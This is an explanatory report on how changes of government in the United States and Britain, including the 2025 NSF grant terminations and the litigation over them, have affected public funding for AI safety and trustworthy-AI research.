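# How changes of government affect public funding for AI safety research

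## How governments grant, redirect and withdraw research money

Governments pay for part of the research on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are safe. In the United States, the money comes through bodies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), which makes grants to universities, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with a small center for testing advanced AI models. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs a testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), and funds research agencies that manage themselves. Elected politicians ultimately oversee all of these bodies, so a change of government can change what they fund. How much and how quickly the funding changes depends on budget rules, which differ greatly between the two countries.

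The changes of government that matter here are recent:

- July 2024, United Kingdom: Keir Starmer's Labour Party won a general election and replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservative government.
- January 2025, United States: Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeded Joe Biden, a Democrat.
- July 2026, United Kingdom: Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister.

Associated Press' *Andy Burnham prepares to take office as U.K. prime minister* (2026) covers a handover within one party. The handover still matters for research budgets because British ministers and their priorities can change without an election. Burnham was the seventh prime minister in a decade, according to CBS News' *Andy Burnham takes the reins as U.K.'s 7th prime minister in* (2026).

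### Safety research and trustworthy AI

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended), robustness (keeping it reliable under unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). US grant programs often use a wider category, trustworthy AI, which adds fairness, privacy, transparency and work on false content such as fabricated images. For example, a study of whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test fits both categories, while a study of whether a hiring tool disadvantages women fits only the wider one.

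The distinction matters because the two were treated differently after January 2025. Research on fairness and false content was exposed to that year's grant terminations, while the White House asked Congress to more than double the budget of NIST's testing center, to $27 million, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing. An estimate that counts every trustworthy-AI grant as safety money will therefore overstate what safety research lost, and one that covers only the testing center will omit what happened in universities.

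### From the president's request to a grant

Federal funding for a graduate student to probe a language model for hidden flaws starts with the president's budget request, which by law is due on the first Monday in February. (NSF's part of the request for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, came out in April.) The request is not binding. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber of Congress analyze it, question agency officials and draft their own bills, according to *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023). The bill that funds NSF also funds NASA, the Justice Department and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*).

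Congress normally funds a program in two steps. It first passes an authorization, a law that creates the program or sets a ceiling on its funding, and then an appropriation, a normally annual law that provides the money. Saturno (2023) points out in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* that Congress may fund an authorized program at a lower level or not at all, even where the authorizing law promises "not less than" a certain sum. It can also appropriate money for a program whose authorization has expired. The two-step order comes from rules the House and Senate made for themselves, and the Constitution does not require it.

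Congress can provide far less money than it authorizes. The CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to *IMHO* (Widder, 2026), an essay on the agency's budget. For fiscal 2027, the act authorized $18.9 billion and the president requested $4.0 billion. House appropriators proposed $7 billion and Senate appropriators about $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a review by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. In early December 2026, Congress had still not agreed on a figure, and a stopgap law was keeping agencies open until December 11. A bill that "authorizes" millions for AI safety therefore permits that funding, but researchers receive none of it unless Congress also appropriates the money.

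Congress appropriates research money in large sums. NSF's main research account got $7,176.5 million in fiscal 2026, and Congress usually gives program-level direction in the reports and explanatory statements that accompany the bill. These documents are not law unless the bill incorporates them, though Saturno and Lynch note that agencies tend to follow them. But agencies sometimes depart from them. In the 2026 spending agreement, Congress directed that no NSF directorate (the agency's large units, mostly organized by field) should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level. By Widder's tally, all six of the older research directorates, including computing, ended up below that floor. Together they lost $860 million, while the account as a whole matched its 2024 total exactly.

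The more specific an instruction from Congress is, the more likely it is to sit in a document without legal force, which makes a small field harder to protect. AI safety is a very specific subject. The House Science Committee's summary of NSF's 2027 request gives a single figure for AI, $655.2 million, with no separate line for safety.

After Congress appropriates money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, releases it to agencies in portions, a step called apportionment. Agencies must also send the appropriations committees a spending plan. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers the medical research agencies, sets the deadline at 45 days after enactment. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), outside scientists review proposals and program officers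 recommend which to fund. When the agency makes an award, it obligates the money, which legally commits the government to pay. NSF put its success rate for competitive proposals at 18 percent and estimated that the president's 2027 request would lower it to 7 percent.

### What a president can do alone

At nearly every one of these steps, the president can act without a vote in Congress. The most visible way is through an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. An order of August 2025 requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants, which an agency can choose whether to award. An appointee must now review these grants after the scientists have judged them and before they are awarded, though the order itself neither creates nor cancels funding. In May 2026, OMB proposed going further. According to *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments,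 Grants*, by the budget tracker fedbudgetguy, its draft rule would let senior officials cancel grants they consider inconsistent with administration policy, whatever the scientific reviewers recommended. The rule was still a proposal in November 2026.

Governments can also affect research funding through staffing. On April 25, 2026, Trump dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board, which governs NSF and approves its major awards. Cuts to ordinary staff can also stall a program that has its full budget, and legal findings on such cuts have varied. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found no violation of budget law in layoffs at three oversight offices of the Department of Homeland Security, but did find one when the federal agency for museums and libraries cut back its functions.

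Governments can also delay research money. A March 2026 report in the journal *Science*, which fedbudgetguy quotes, described OMB using apportionment, historically a routine step, to slow the release of research funds. Widder writes that by late June NSF had made roughly half as many awards as at the same point a year earlier. In October the *New York Times* reported, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget.

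An administration can also end grants that an agency has already awarded. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) traces the initiative for NSF's terminations to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and reports that the White House also flagged awards.

### Impoundment and rescission

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's ability to delay or withhold money that Congress has enacted, whether by action or inaction. This practice is called impoundment. *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide to the law by the federal auditor GAO, describes two procedures open to a president who notifies Congress. A deferral is a temporary delay that must end by the close of the fiscal year. It is allowed only to provide for contingencies, to achieve savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements,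 or where another law specifically provides for it. A rescission is a permanent cancellation. The president may propose one for any policy reason and may withhold the money for 45 days of continuous congressional session while Congress considers it. If Congress has not passed a bill approving the cancellation by then, the agency must make the money available again.

An administration that dislikes a program may ask Congress to cancel its funding, but it may not lawfully withhold the money for that reason. In *Application of the Impoundment Control Act to Renew America's Schools Program Appropriations* (2025), GAO applied this rule to the Department of Energy and found that the department had violated the act by withholding school funds for policy reasons.

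Congress seldom agrees to cancel funding when a president asks. The Rescissions Act of July 2025 was the first success for a president under this procedure since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). The Trump administration has also avoided the vote by using pocket rescissions, in which the president sends the proposal so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. GAO holds that this is illegal. Trump used a pocket rescission in 2025 against $4.9 billion of foreign aid. A federal judge ordered the administration to release billions of it, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding about $4 billion, giving heavy weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. In September 2026, with five days of the fiscal year left, Trump used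 one against domestic programs (PBS News, *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending*, 2026). The sum was $810 million, according to McDaniel's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026). Most of it was for services to refugees and migrant children. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the move illegal.

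Whether terminating a research grant counts as impoundment is a harder question. GAO decided in August 2025 that terminations at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, did count because the agency had “eliminated obligations entirely” by ending grants it had already awarded, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. An agency that cancels one grant and promptly spends the money on another would seem to have a stronger legal case, since Congress appropriated a sum for research and did not pick the projects.

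The 1974 act is hard to enforce. The White House treats GAO's findings as the opinions of a legislative agency and says they do not bind it. GAO can sue but has not, and Collins told reporters that its acting head was wary of going to court without Congress's direct approval. It is unclear whether anyone else can sue under the act, because the Supreme Court suggested in 2025 that outside groups may lack standing. Individual judges have still intervened. One temporarily stopped $56 million for housing services from expiring at the end of September 2026, but such rulings may come too late for a laboratory that loses its funding in the spring.

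### The three stages of British money

British ministers face fewer obstacles, because the party in government normally controls the House of Commons, which approves the spending. How firm a British funding figure is depends on the stage it has reached. A minister's announcement states an intention, and the Treasury may not have set money aside for it. In a spending review, the Treasury sets each department's budget, usually for several years. Legal authority to spend comes last, when Parliament approves the department's annual Estimate early in the financial year. A Supplementary Estimate adjusts it toward the end of the year.

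DSIT (2025), a memorandum explaining the department's Estimate for 2025–26, has examples of each. In March 2025 the government announced £42 million for trials of AI in public services. In July DSIT still listed that £42 million among its spending pressures, to be reviewed before the Supplementary Estimate, so the money was apparently not yet in the total before Parliament. The budget for the year as a whole was much firmer. The government had confirmed it on October 30, 2024, less than four months after Starmer took office, and the capital total that DSIT later put to Parliament, £14,669.5 million, was within 0.1 percent of the spending review figure. (Research and development counts as capital spending in British accounts.)

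Parliament votes on broad totals for the whole department (four budget limits and a cash requirement), and ministers have a lot of freedom within them. DSIT's breakdown of its main areas of spending includes a £183.7 million line for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder of high-risk research, but no line for AISI, which is part of the department. In July, DSIT held the money for the AI Research Resource, a program of public computers for AI research, under one heading and planned to reallocate it during the year.

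The total that Parliament votes is also a ceiling. Britain has no counterpart to the US Impoundment Control Act, so a department can legally spend less than its limit. A new government can therefore drop a project without Parliament's approval, as Starmer's ministers did in 2024 with computers that Sunak's government had promised. A government that supports a project can restore it quickly for the same reason.

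### Amount, subject, name and independence

A new government can change how much money research receives, what it studies, what the program or body is called, and how independently people choose and carry out the work. It can change one of these without changing the others. NIST's testing center began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and has had two other names since. The 2027 request would raise its budget by $16 million, and part of that increase would go to publishing evaluations of advanced models and “promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values.” The center's budget would grow even though its renaming suggests a retreat from safety. Finding out whether the testing itself has changed requires looking at what the center tests.

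Changing the amount of research funding formally requires an act of Congress in the United States, while in Britain it requires agreement between a department and the Treasury. Changing the subject matter is easier in both countries, because lawmakers approve money in amounts far larger than any one research topic receives. A body that exists only by executive decision is easy to rename. British ministers needed no new law to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

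Independence is the hardest of the four to measure. It depends on both law and habit, which determine whether scientists or political appointees make the final decision on a grant, and whether a testing body can publish a result that embarrasses its minister. A body such as ARIA, which a minister funds but its own board runs, formally has more independence than a unit inside a department. Budget tables are a poor guide to independence. The National Science Board had no members by July 2026, although Congress had given it $5.1 million for that fiscal year, the same as the year before.

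## The US grant terminations of 2025

On Friday, April 18, 2025, three months into Trump's second term, NSF began cancelling research grants it had already awarded. In a statement of priorities published the same day, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, wrote that efforts to bring more people into science had to be open to all Americans, and that research that mattered only to groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex no longer served NSF's priorities. In the accompanying questions and answers, NSF (2025) said the work it was ending included projects on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice, and misinformation and disinformation. AI research was not a target, and NSF named AI among the administration's priorities. The AI projects that lost their grants therefore probably lost them because of other aspects of their work.

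A court had already barred NSF from terminating active awards to comply with Trump's executive orders, according to *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (Miller and Zimmer, 2025). The ban was part of a temporary restraining order that also lifted the administration's January freeze on payments for existing NSF grants. NSF said it was not violating the order because it was still funding the awards that matched its own priorities. Yet its explanation for dropping misinformation research opens by citing a presidential action of January 20, which makes it hard to tell the agency's priorities from the president's orders. Panchanathan stepped down the following week. When Education Week (2025) asked how NSF had chosen the grants, a spokesperson declined to comment.

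### Misinformation research and protected speech

NSF cited free speech to justify ending misinformation research. In his January 20 order, quoted in Eos, Trump accused the federal government of having infringed Americans' speech rights while claiming to combat misinformation. NSF then said it would not support research on combating misinformation that "could be used to infringe" on protected speech in order to advance a preferred narrative. This standard depends on how somebody might use the findings, so a project can fail it even if the researchers never restricted anyone's speech.

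Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, found little in the cancelled grants to support many conservatives' belief that officials had used university researchers as proxies to get posts removed from social media. None of the abstracts that the *New York Times* reviewed called for censoring content, and one of the lost grants paid for work on getting around censorship in China. Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* found no study that appeared to involve working with a platform to take posts down. NSF had funded the subject under both parties, making 174 awards that mentioned misinformation or disinformation during Trump's first term and 207 under Biden. NSF described a danger in how other people might later use the findings, which an abstract cannot show, but the same could be said of almost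 any research on persuasion.

### Weekly rounds and no appeals

By the Monday after the first notices, NSF had cancelled more than 400 awards. A program director told Miller and Zimmer that most of them came from its divisions for research on learning and for equity in science education. More cancellations followed each Friday, and the total passed 1,000 by early May and 1,400 by mid-May. By May 28 it was above 1,700, and every NSF directorate had lost grants, according to *Researchers Scramble Following NSF Grant Cuts* (Zhang, 2025). At Michigan State University, a project for students transferring from community colleges lost eleven paid positions within days of losing its grant.

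According to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, NSF normally ends an award early only after looking for evidence that the grantee has broken its terms, and the grantee can appeal. In April 2025 the agency told universities that its termination decisions were final because it had not accused anyone of misconduct or of breaking the rules, so there was nothing to dispute. Myers reports that NSF's written policies did provide for appeals, and some researchers filed them anyway.

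### Award value and unspent money

Estimates of what NSF cut range from $233 million to more than $1 billion. They cover different dates and count money differently. Universities draw down a grant as they spend it. If a university has already drawn $700,000 of a $1 million award, a list of award values shows $1 million, but the termination withdraws only $300,000. Grant Witness, a project that tracks the cancellations through government databases and researchers' own reports, gives the unpaid amount in its *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026).

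| Date | Awards | Sum | What the sum measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 18, 2025 | 402 | $233 million | "Savings" announced by DOGE | Miller and Zimmer |
| Late April 2025 | About 430 | $328 million | Apparently full award value | Nextgov/FCW |
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 1,400 | Over $1 billion | Full award value | Myers |
| March 23, 2026 | All not reinstated | $693 million | Awarded money never paid out | Grant Witness |

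The two April figures cover nearly the same awards. The 28 or so extra grants on the longer list would have to average more than $3 million each to explain the $95 million gap, but the average grant on that list was worth about $760,000. DOGE was therefore probably subtracting at least some of the money that universities had already spent, but it is doubtful that it subtracted enough. If $233 million was unspent, about 70 percent of the money remained. Indicator confirmed 25 terminated misinformation grants worth $24.5 million and found that only about $7.5 million, or 30 percent, remained. The education grants that made up most of the first round may have been newer, but nobody has shown that they were.

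The best available figure for what researchers lost is $693 million, which excludes grants that NSF has since reinstated. The cuts at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were larger. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counts more than 3,800 grants terminated or frozen across the two agencies, with about $3 billion still unspent.

### How much of it was AI safety research

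There is no reliable count of the AI awards or the technical safety awards among the 1,700 terminated, because neither NSF nor Grant Witness sorts them that way. Grant Witness breaks its totals down by state and institution, and NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025.

Counts of grants in other subjects at least narrow the range. EdSurge's *Hundreds of STEM Grants Have Been Terminated* (2025) reports 417 terminated awards for research on science and mathematics education, worth more than $322 million, when the total was just over 1,000. Indicator searched NSF's award database in April and found 136 grants on misinformation, worth $93.9 million in all, that the new policy might affect.

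The AI projects that reporters described individually fall on the trustworthy-AI side of the line or outside both categories:

- Deepfakes: the Rochester Institute of Technology lost a grant for a tool to detect video and photos fabricated with AI. Shweta Jain lost one for establishing where an image or video came from.
- Misinformation and fairness: Shiri Dori-Hacohen was using AI to find false or biased health information that disproportionately hurts minority groups.
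- Education: Casey Fiesler at the University of Colorado Boulder and Danaé Metaxa at the University of Pennsylvania were both teaching people how AI works.

None of these is technical safety research, but such work may still have been cut. Reporters were looking for grants on diversity and misinformation, and a cancelled interpretability project would not have stood out. Nextgov/FCW also lists "artificial intelligence advancement" and the protection of cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control, such as power grids) among the cancelled topics, but does not describe the projects.

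Technical projects could also lose money because of how their proposals described participants. Portland State University lost almost $1 million for internships at semiconductor companies, a field the administration wants to expand. Andrea Goforth, one of the professors in charge, told Zhang that the program's name, "Diverse Internships in Semiconductor Careers", was the likely cause. George Mason University lost a grant to attract students to quantum technology after discussing underrepresented groups in its proposal. NSF had for years asked applicants to explain how their work would broaden participation in science, so a robustness project that promised to recruit more women would have faced the same risk.

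Searching the abstracts for words such as "safety", "robust" and "alignment" would not give a reliable count of terminated AI safety grants, because engineers also use these words about bridges and engines. NSF's own keyword searches had the same weakness. The available evidence suggests that technical AI safety was a small and mostly accidental part of the losses, while trustworthy-AI research on false content was a deliberate target.

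### Casey Fiesler's grant

Fiesler, a professor of information science, held three NSF grants in April 2025. KUNC's *A CU professor got a grant to teach kids about artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that one grant, worth about $268,000, paid for social media content to help young people understand how AI works. Fiesler told Miller and Zimmer that this was the one "I thought was totally safe."

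The termination notice came late on April 18, more than a year before the grant was due to end. NSF gave no reason specific to the project. Fiesler guessed that the word "misinformation" in the abstract had drawn attention. The project aimed to correct misconceptions about AI, which was also a priority of Trump's Department of Education, as IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* points out. Five days after the notice, Trump signed an executive order promoting AI education for young Americans. Three days later, Metaxa, who was developing a curriculum on AI literacy, lost a grant, according to The Hechinger Report.

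NSF's rules for closing a terminated grant gave researchers little chance to finish their work. The agency emailed the university's research office and then moved the award's end date to the day of termination. The university had 30 days to submit an itemized account of its costs from before that date. NSF would make one final payment and consider no adjustments afterward. It also waived the report in which researchers normally tell the public what a project achieved.

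Fiesler's grant was for public education about AI, so it should not be counted as an AI safety award. Its termination still shows how crudely grants could be selected, since a program officer who read the whole proposal could have seen that it had nothing to do with policing political speech.

### The priorities clause and the August 2025 order

NSF told universities that their awards "no longer effectuate the program goals or agency priorities." The phrase comes from OMB's guidance on federal grants, which agencies include in the conditions of each award. NSF applies the current version to awards made since October 1, 2024. Under that version, an agency may end a grant under its own terms, including, as far as the law allows, when the grant no longer serves the agency's priorities.

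The guidance does not specify whether those priorities are the ones the agency had when it made the award or the ones a new administration brings in. The government's position is roughly that a new administration's priorities count, which would leave every multi-year grant open to termination after a change of president. A federal judge in Massachusetts rejected that position on July 17, 2026, in a case about billions of dollars in grants (Gillies 2026, *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*). The judge held that the administration cannot use a shift in policy to change the terms of existing awards and then cancel them, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*.

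Trump had by then moved to close this gap for future grants. His order of August 7, 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, put political appointees into grant review. It directs them to use their own judgment instead of routinely deferring to the scientific reviewers, and it requires discretionary awards to advance the president's policy priorities. Its instructions on termination matter more for grants already under way. The order directs OMB to revise its guidance so that agencies can end any discretionary grant "for convenience", a government contracting term meaning without any fault by the recipient. It also directs agencies to write that power into new awards where they can.

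A university that accepts such a condition cannot easily argue later that the government changed the terms, so the Massachusetts ruling may protect older grants much better than new ones. According to Granted AI, a grant-services company, the rule OMB proposed in May 2026 would extend the wider power to every grant-making agency. For a four-year AI safety project that starts now, the terms of the award could matter more than any court ruling on the 2025 terminations.

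### Thakur v. Trump

Six University of California researchers, including the physician Neeta Thakur, filed the main lawsuit over NSF's terminations on June 4, 2025, on behalf of colleagues across the university. They had lost grants from NSF, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). On June 23, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction requiring the three agencies to restore the grants while the case continued.

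Lin's injunction covered two groups of researchers. The form-letter group had received standard notices with no explanation specific to their grants, and Lin found that this was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the usual ground for striking down an agency decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. The DEI group had lost grants because of Trump's orders against diversity programs, and Lin found that this probably violated the First Amendment. NSF reinstated 114 awards by June 30 but kept their original end dates, so researchers who needed to make up the lost weeks had to request an extension.

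On August 21, 2025, the Supreme Court undercut half of the injunction with an order in a separate case about NIH grants. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue the government in federal district court, but not for what is really a breach of contract. Under the Tucker Act, those claims go to the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court reasoned that a demand to restore a research grant is a demand for money the government had promised, and so belongs in the claims court. It left in place the part of the lower court's judgment that struck down NIH's policy directives. A district court can therefore strike down the policy behind a termination but not restore the grant.

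For a scientist whose grant has been terminated, the Court of Federal Claims is a poor substitute for a district court. It can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant. A contract claim also normally has to come from a party to the contract, and the formal recipient of a grant is usually the university. The plaintiffs in *Thakur v. Trump* argued that the Tucker Act could not apply to people who had no contract with the government. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument on May 26, 2026, and withdrew the injunction for the form-letter group. Researchers in that group may have no court that can hear their complaint unless their university sues.

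The DEI group won. The judges agreed that the government may stop funding programs it no longer considers to be in the public interest, but held that it may not keep a program running while terminating individual grants because of the recipients' perceived views. The government had not disputed that perceived views were the reason for the terminations. It described each grant as a separate program, which the court called a mistake. It also argued that competitive grants are exempt because agencies have to choose among applicants. The court answered that judging quality in a competition is different from punishing a viewpoint in a particular decision.

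The protection for AI research is uneven. A University of California project on whether hiring software disadvantages women could plausibly fall within the DEI group, but a project on deepfakes probably could not. The Ninth Circuit lists eight executive orders that the researchers blame for the terminations, but not the free-speech order that NSF cited against misinformation research. A misinformation researcher could bring a new First Amendment claim, but would have to show that studying misinformation expresses a view, whereas the court found that the term "DEI" inherently does. A researcher whose technical safety grant NSF cancelled by form letter, with no viewpoint in dispute, has the weakest claim.

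The ruling also leaves the government free to close a program entirely. NSF has been planning to phase out an office that pays for 64 percent of US research in the social sciences, and researchers have sued to stop the plan, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*. The viewpoint argument that succeeded in *Thakur* would be harder to make against a cut to a whole field.

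### The Berkeley suspensions and the litigation in late 2026

After the summer of 2025, terminations at NSF nearly stopped. Then in April 2026 the agency suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that the researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. In *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, Ross (2026) notes that the grants covered a wide range of subjects and that NSF had terminated two of them in 2025 and restored them under the *Thakur* injunction. Ross, who helped build the Grant Witness database, interprets the suspensions as a new way to target a university that had beaten the agency in court. The mix of subjects is consistent with that interpretation, but also with a genuine audit of one campus. In May, Grant Witness detected NSF's first outright termination of the year, of a grant that appeared to concern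 diversity.

A suspension stops the money as effectively as a termination, but it is harder to detect. Agencies do not treat it as a final action, so it never appears in public grant records, and trackers learn of it only if researchers report it. It is also harder to challenge under *Thakur*, because the stated reason is a breach of grant conditions rather than a viewpoint. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated indefinite suspensions that NSF had imposed that July as covered by the injunction in *Thakur v. Trump* (2025). But that protection came from the form-letter group's claim, which the Ninth Circuit has since rejected.

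On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal against the First Amendment ruling, as ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026) reports. The justices gave no reasons and none publicly dissented, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). The injunction therefore remains in place for the DEI group's NSF and NEH grants, but the refusal does not endorse the Ninth Circuit's reasoning or extend it nationwide. The researchers have settled their claims over EPA grants. The district court has yet to rule on their challenge to Department of Energy terminations, and the administration could return to the Supreme Court after a final judgment.

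Researchers elsewhere have had less success. Another district court allowed NSF to go ahead with more than 1,700 cancellations, according to a summary in Feedbagel's *NSF Awards Plummet to Historic Lows*. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against the administration's mass freeze of grants from two Biden-era laws on climate and infrastructure, but said courts cannot force agencies to pay out the grants. Fiesler, who is in Colorado, is outside the group that *Thakur* protects.

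## The proposed US science cuts for 2026 and 2027 and what Congress did

The grant terminations took back about $700 million that NSF had already awarded, and Trump's budget requests would have cut far more. For fiscal 2026 he requested $3.9 billion for NSF, 57 percent less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). NIST would have lost 28 percent. Congress rejected nearly all of these proposed cuts. Since 2024 it has kept NSF's funding close to $9 billion a year, although Biden requested more and Trump requested less than half that amount.

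The amounts below are in billions of dollars. The last column excludes earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress reserve for named local projects. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists earmarks separately.

| Fiscal year | Requested by | NSF request | NSF enacted | NIST request | NIST enacted | NIST enacted, without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Biden | 11.3 | 9.06 | 1.6 | 1.46 | 1.16 |
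| 2025 | Biden | 10.2 | 9.06 | 1.5 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 2026 | Trump | 3.90 | 8.75 | 0.83 | 1.85 | 1.18 |
| 2027 | Trump | 3.96 | None yet (House committee 7.0, Senate committee 8.8) | — | None yet (Senate committee 1.1) | — |

### The administration's case

NSF wrote in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) that money was tight and that it would concentrate on technologies vital to the country's future. On its *FY 2027 Budget Request* web page, it wrote more bluntly of "eliminating woke and weaponized grant programs." For 2027, the White House proposed $1.5 trillion for defense and a 10 percent cut to the other programs that Congress funds each year, according to Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*.

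The 2026 request fits the argument about priorities better than the one about diversity programs. It shielded two fields, AI and quantum information science, and AI would have received $655.2 million, 3 percent more than in 2024. Diversity programs cannot explain cuts of this size, since NSF's directorate for mathematics and physical sciences would have lost $1.0 billion, or 67 percent, while programs for historically Black colleges and universities would have lost about 10 percent.

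The same request protected AI research less than the AI total suggests, because it would have cut NSF's computing directorate by 65 percent, to $346.3 million. The AI total was nearly twice that, so at least 47 percent of it would have come from other parts of NSF. NSF says its AI spending covers many fields and includes education, workforce training and infrastructure. A computer scientist seeking a grant for work on robustness or interpretability could therefore have faced a far smaller budget even as NSF's AI total rose.

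For 2027 Trump requested almost exactly the same amount for AI as for 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that this was a 32 percent cut from the 2025 level. That implies NSF counted roughly $960 million of AI spending in 2025, about 50 percent more than in 2024. It is unclear how much of that growth was new work and how much was existing work newly labeled as AI.

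### The January 2026 appropriation

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, but neither went along with the cuts Trump requested. In 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $9.0 billion for NSF, and the House committee proposed $7.0 billion. After a 43-day government shutdown that fall, the House passed the final package on January 8, 2026, and the Senate on January 15, with support from both parties, according to Klein (2026). Trump signed it on January 23. NSF received more than twice what he had requested. Few other agencies received more than double their requests, but the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) finds that all five of the largest research agencies got more than Trump had asked for. Congress largely followed his request for defense research.

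NSF's 2026 budget was 3 percent lower than the amount Congress had approved for 2025, but less than 1 percent lower than the amount NSF actually had that year. The difference was $234 million for research facilities, which Congress had labeled as emergency spending and Trump cancelled by declaring that there was no emergency.

Although the agency's total was nearly flat, its older research directorates shrank. The directorate for technology and partnerships, which is closer to industry, grew by 46 percent between 2024 and 2026, according to Widder's figures.

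### Earmarks and NIST's laboratories

NIST's total funding rose by 60 percent in 2026, to $1.85 billion, but earmarks for outside projects made up $663 million, or 96 percent, of the $690 million increase. Money for repairing NIST's own buildings rose by $40 million, and the laboratory budget fell by $13 million, to $843.9 million.

Politicians have an incentive to obscure how much research funding is earmarked. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, a Democratic summary of the law, credits Congress with $1.25 billion for NIST research in fields such as AI and quantum science, but about a third of that sum was earmarks. NIST's managers planned to protect emerging technologies, cybersecurity, communications and measurement services, and to spread the laboratory cut over everything else.

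Earmarks will also distort comparisons for 2027. The $1.1 billion for NIST in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* is close to what the agency received in 2026 without earmarks, but 40 percent less than its 2026 total with them. Because local projects can move NIST's total by hundreds of millions of dollars, that total is useless for judging how its AI testing center is faring, since the center's budget is roughly $11 million.

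### Money that NSF did not spend

NSF had its appropriation by late January 2026. By July 5 it had committed only $2.2 billion to grants, compared with $2.7 billion at the same point in 2025 and an average of $3.4 billion in 2021–24, according to AAU, the association of leading US research universities. Grant Witness (2026) found that NSF stopped making awards for a week in June.

NSF ended the year with more than $1 billion uncommitted. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) cites Grant Witness figures showing that NSF committed $6.4 billion in research funds, down from $8.3 billion the year before. The exact amount left over is uncertain. The *New York Times* put it at $1.4 billion, while an OMB document approved in August projected $1.7 billion.

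An NSF spokesperson told Physics Today that the shutdown had affected the timing of awards (*The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*, 2026). That may explain the slow pace of awards in winter, but not why OMB was planning in August for so much money to be left over. NIH also started slowly, yet it spent its entire budget of about $34 billion for outside research.

The better explanation is that the administration wanted the money for something else. *Nature* reported that NSF was holding back about $1 billion for the Grand Research Challenges, an initiative of the White House science office. NSF's spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the agency had carried money over for priorities "aligned with broader administration initiatives." *Eos* described cuts to hundreds of NSF programs in June, including $200 million from biology, and a memo telling staff not to inform researchers.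 Unnamed sources suspected that this money was for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion program for independent research teams.

None of this money has expired, because NSF has two years to commit its research appropriation. It normally commits the money in the first year, and Neal Lane, who ran the agency under Bill Clinton, called withholding this much in one year unprecedented. Even if the money hasn't expired, a delay can violate the Impoundment Control Act if the reason is a policy preference, and NSF's stated reason sounds like a policy preference. NSF could reply that new programs take time to design.

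AI research may eventually get some of the money back. The Grand Research Challenges cover AI and advanced materials, among other fields, according to Wen's *China Science Daily* article (2026), which summarizes *Nature*'s reporting. Wen also describes how the AI label helped in the social sciences directorate, which Trump wants to close. By late August, the directorate had made only 84 new awards, about 11 percent of its usual number, mainly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Sociology and political science got none. But a White House initiative gives the administration more say over which AI questions researchers study, and those may not include safety.

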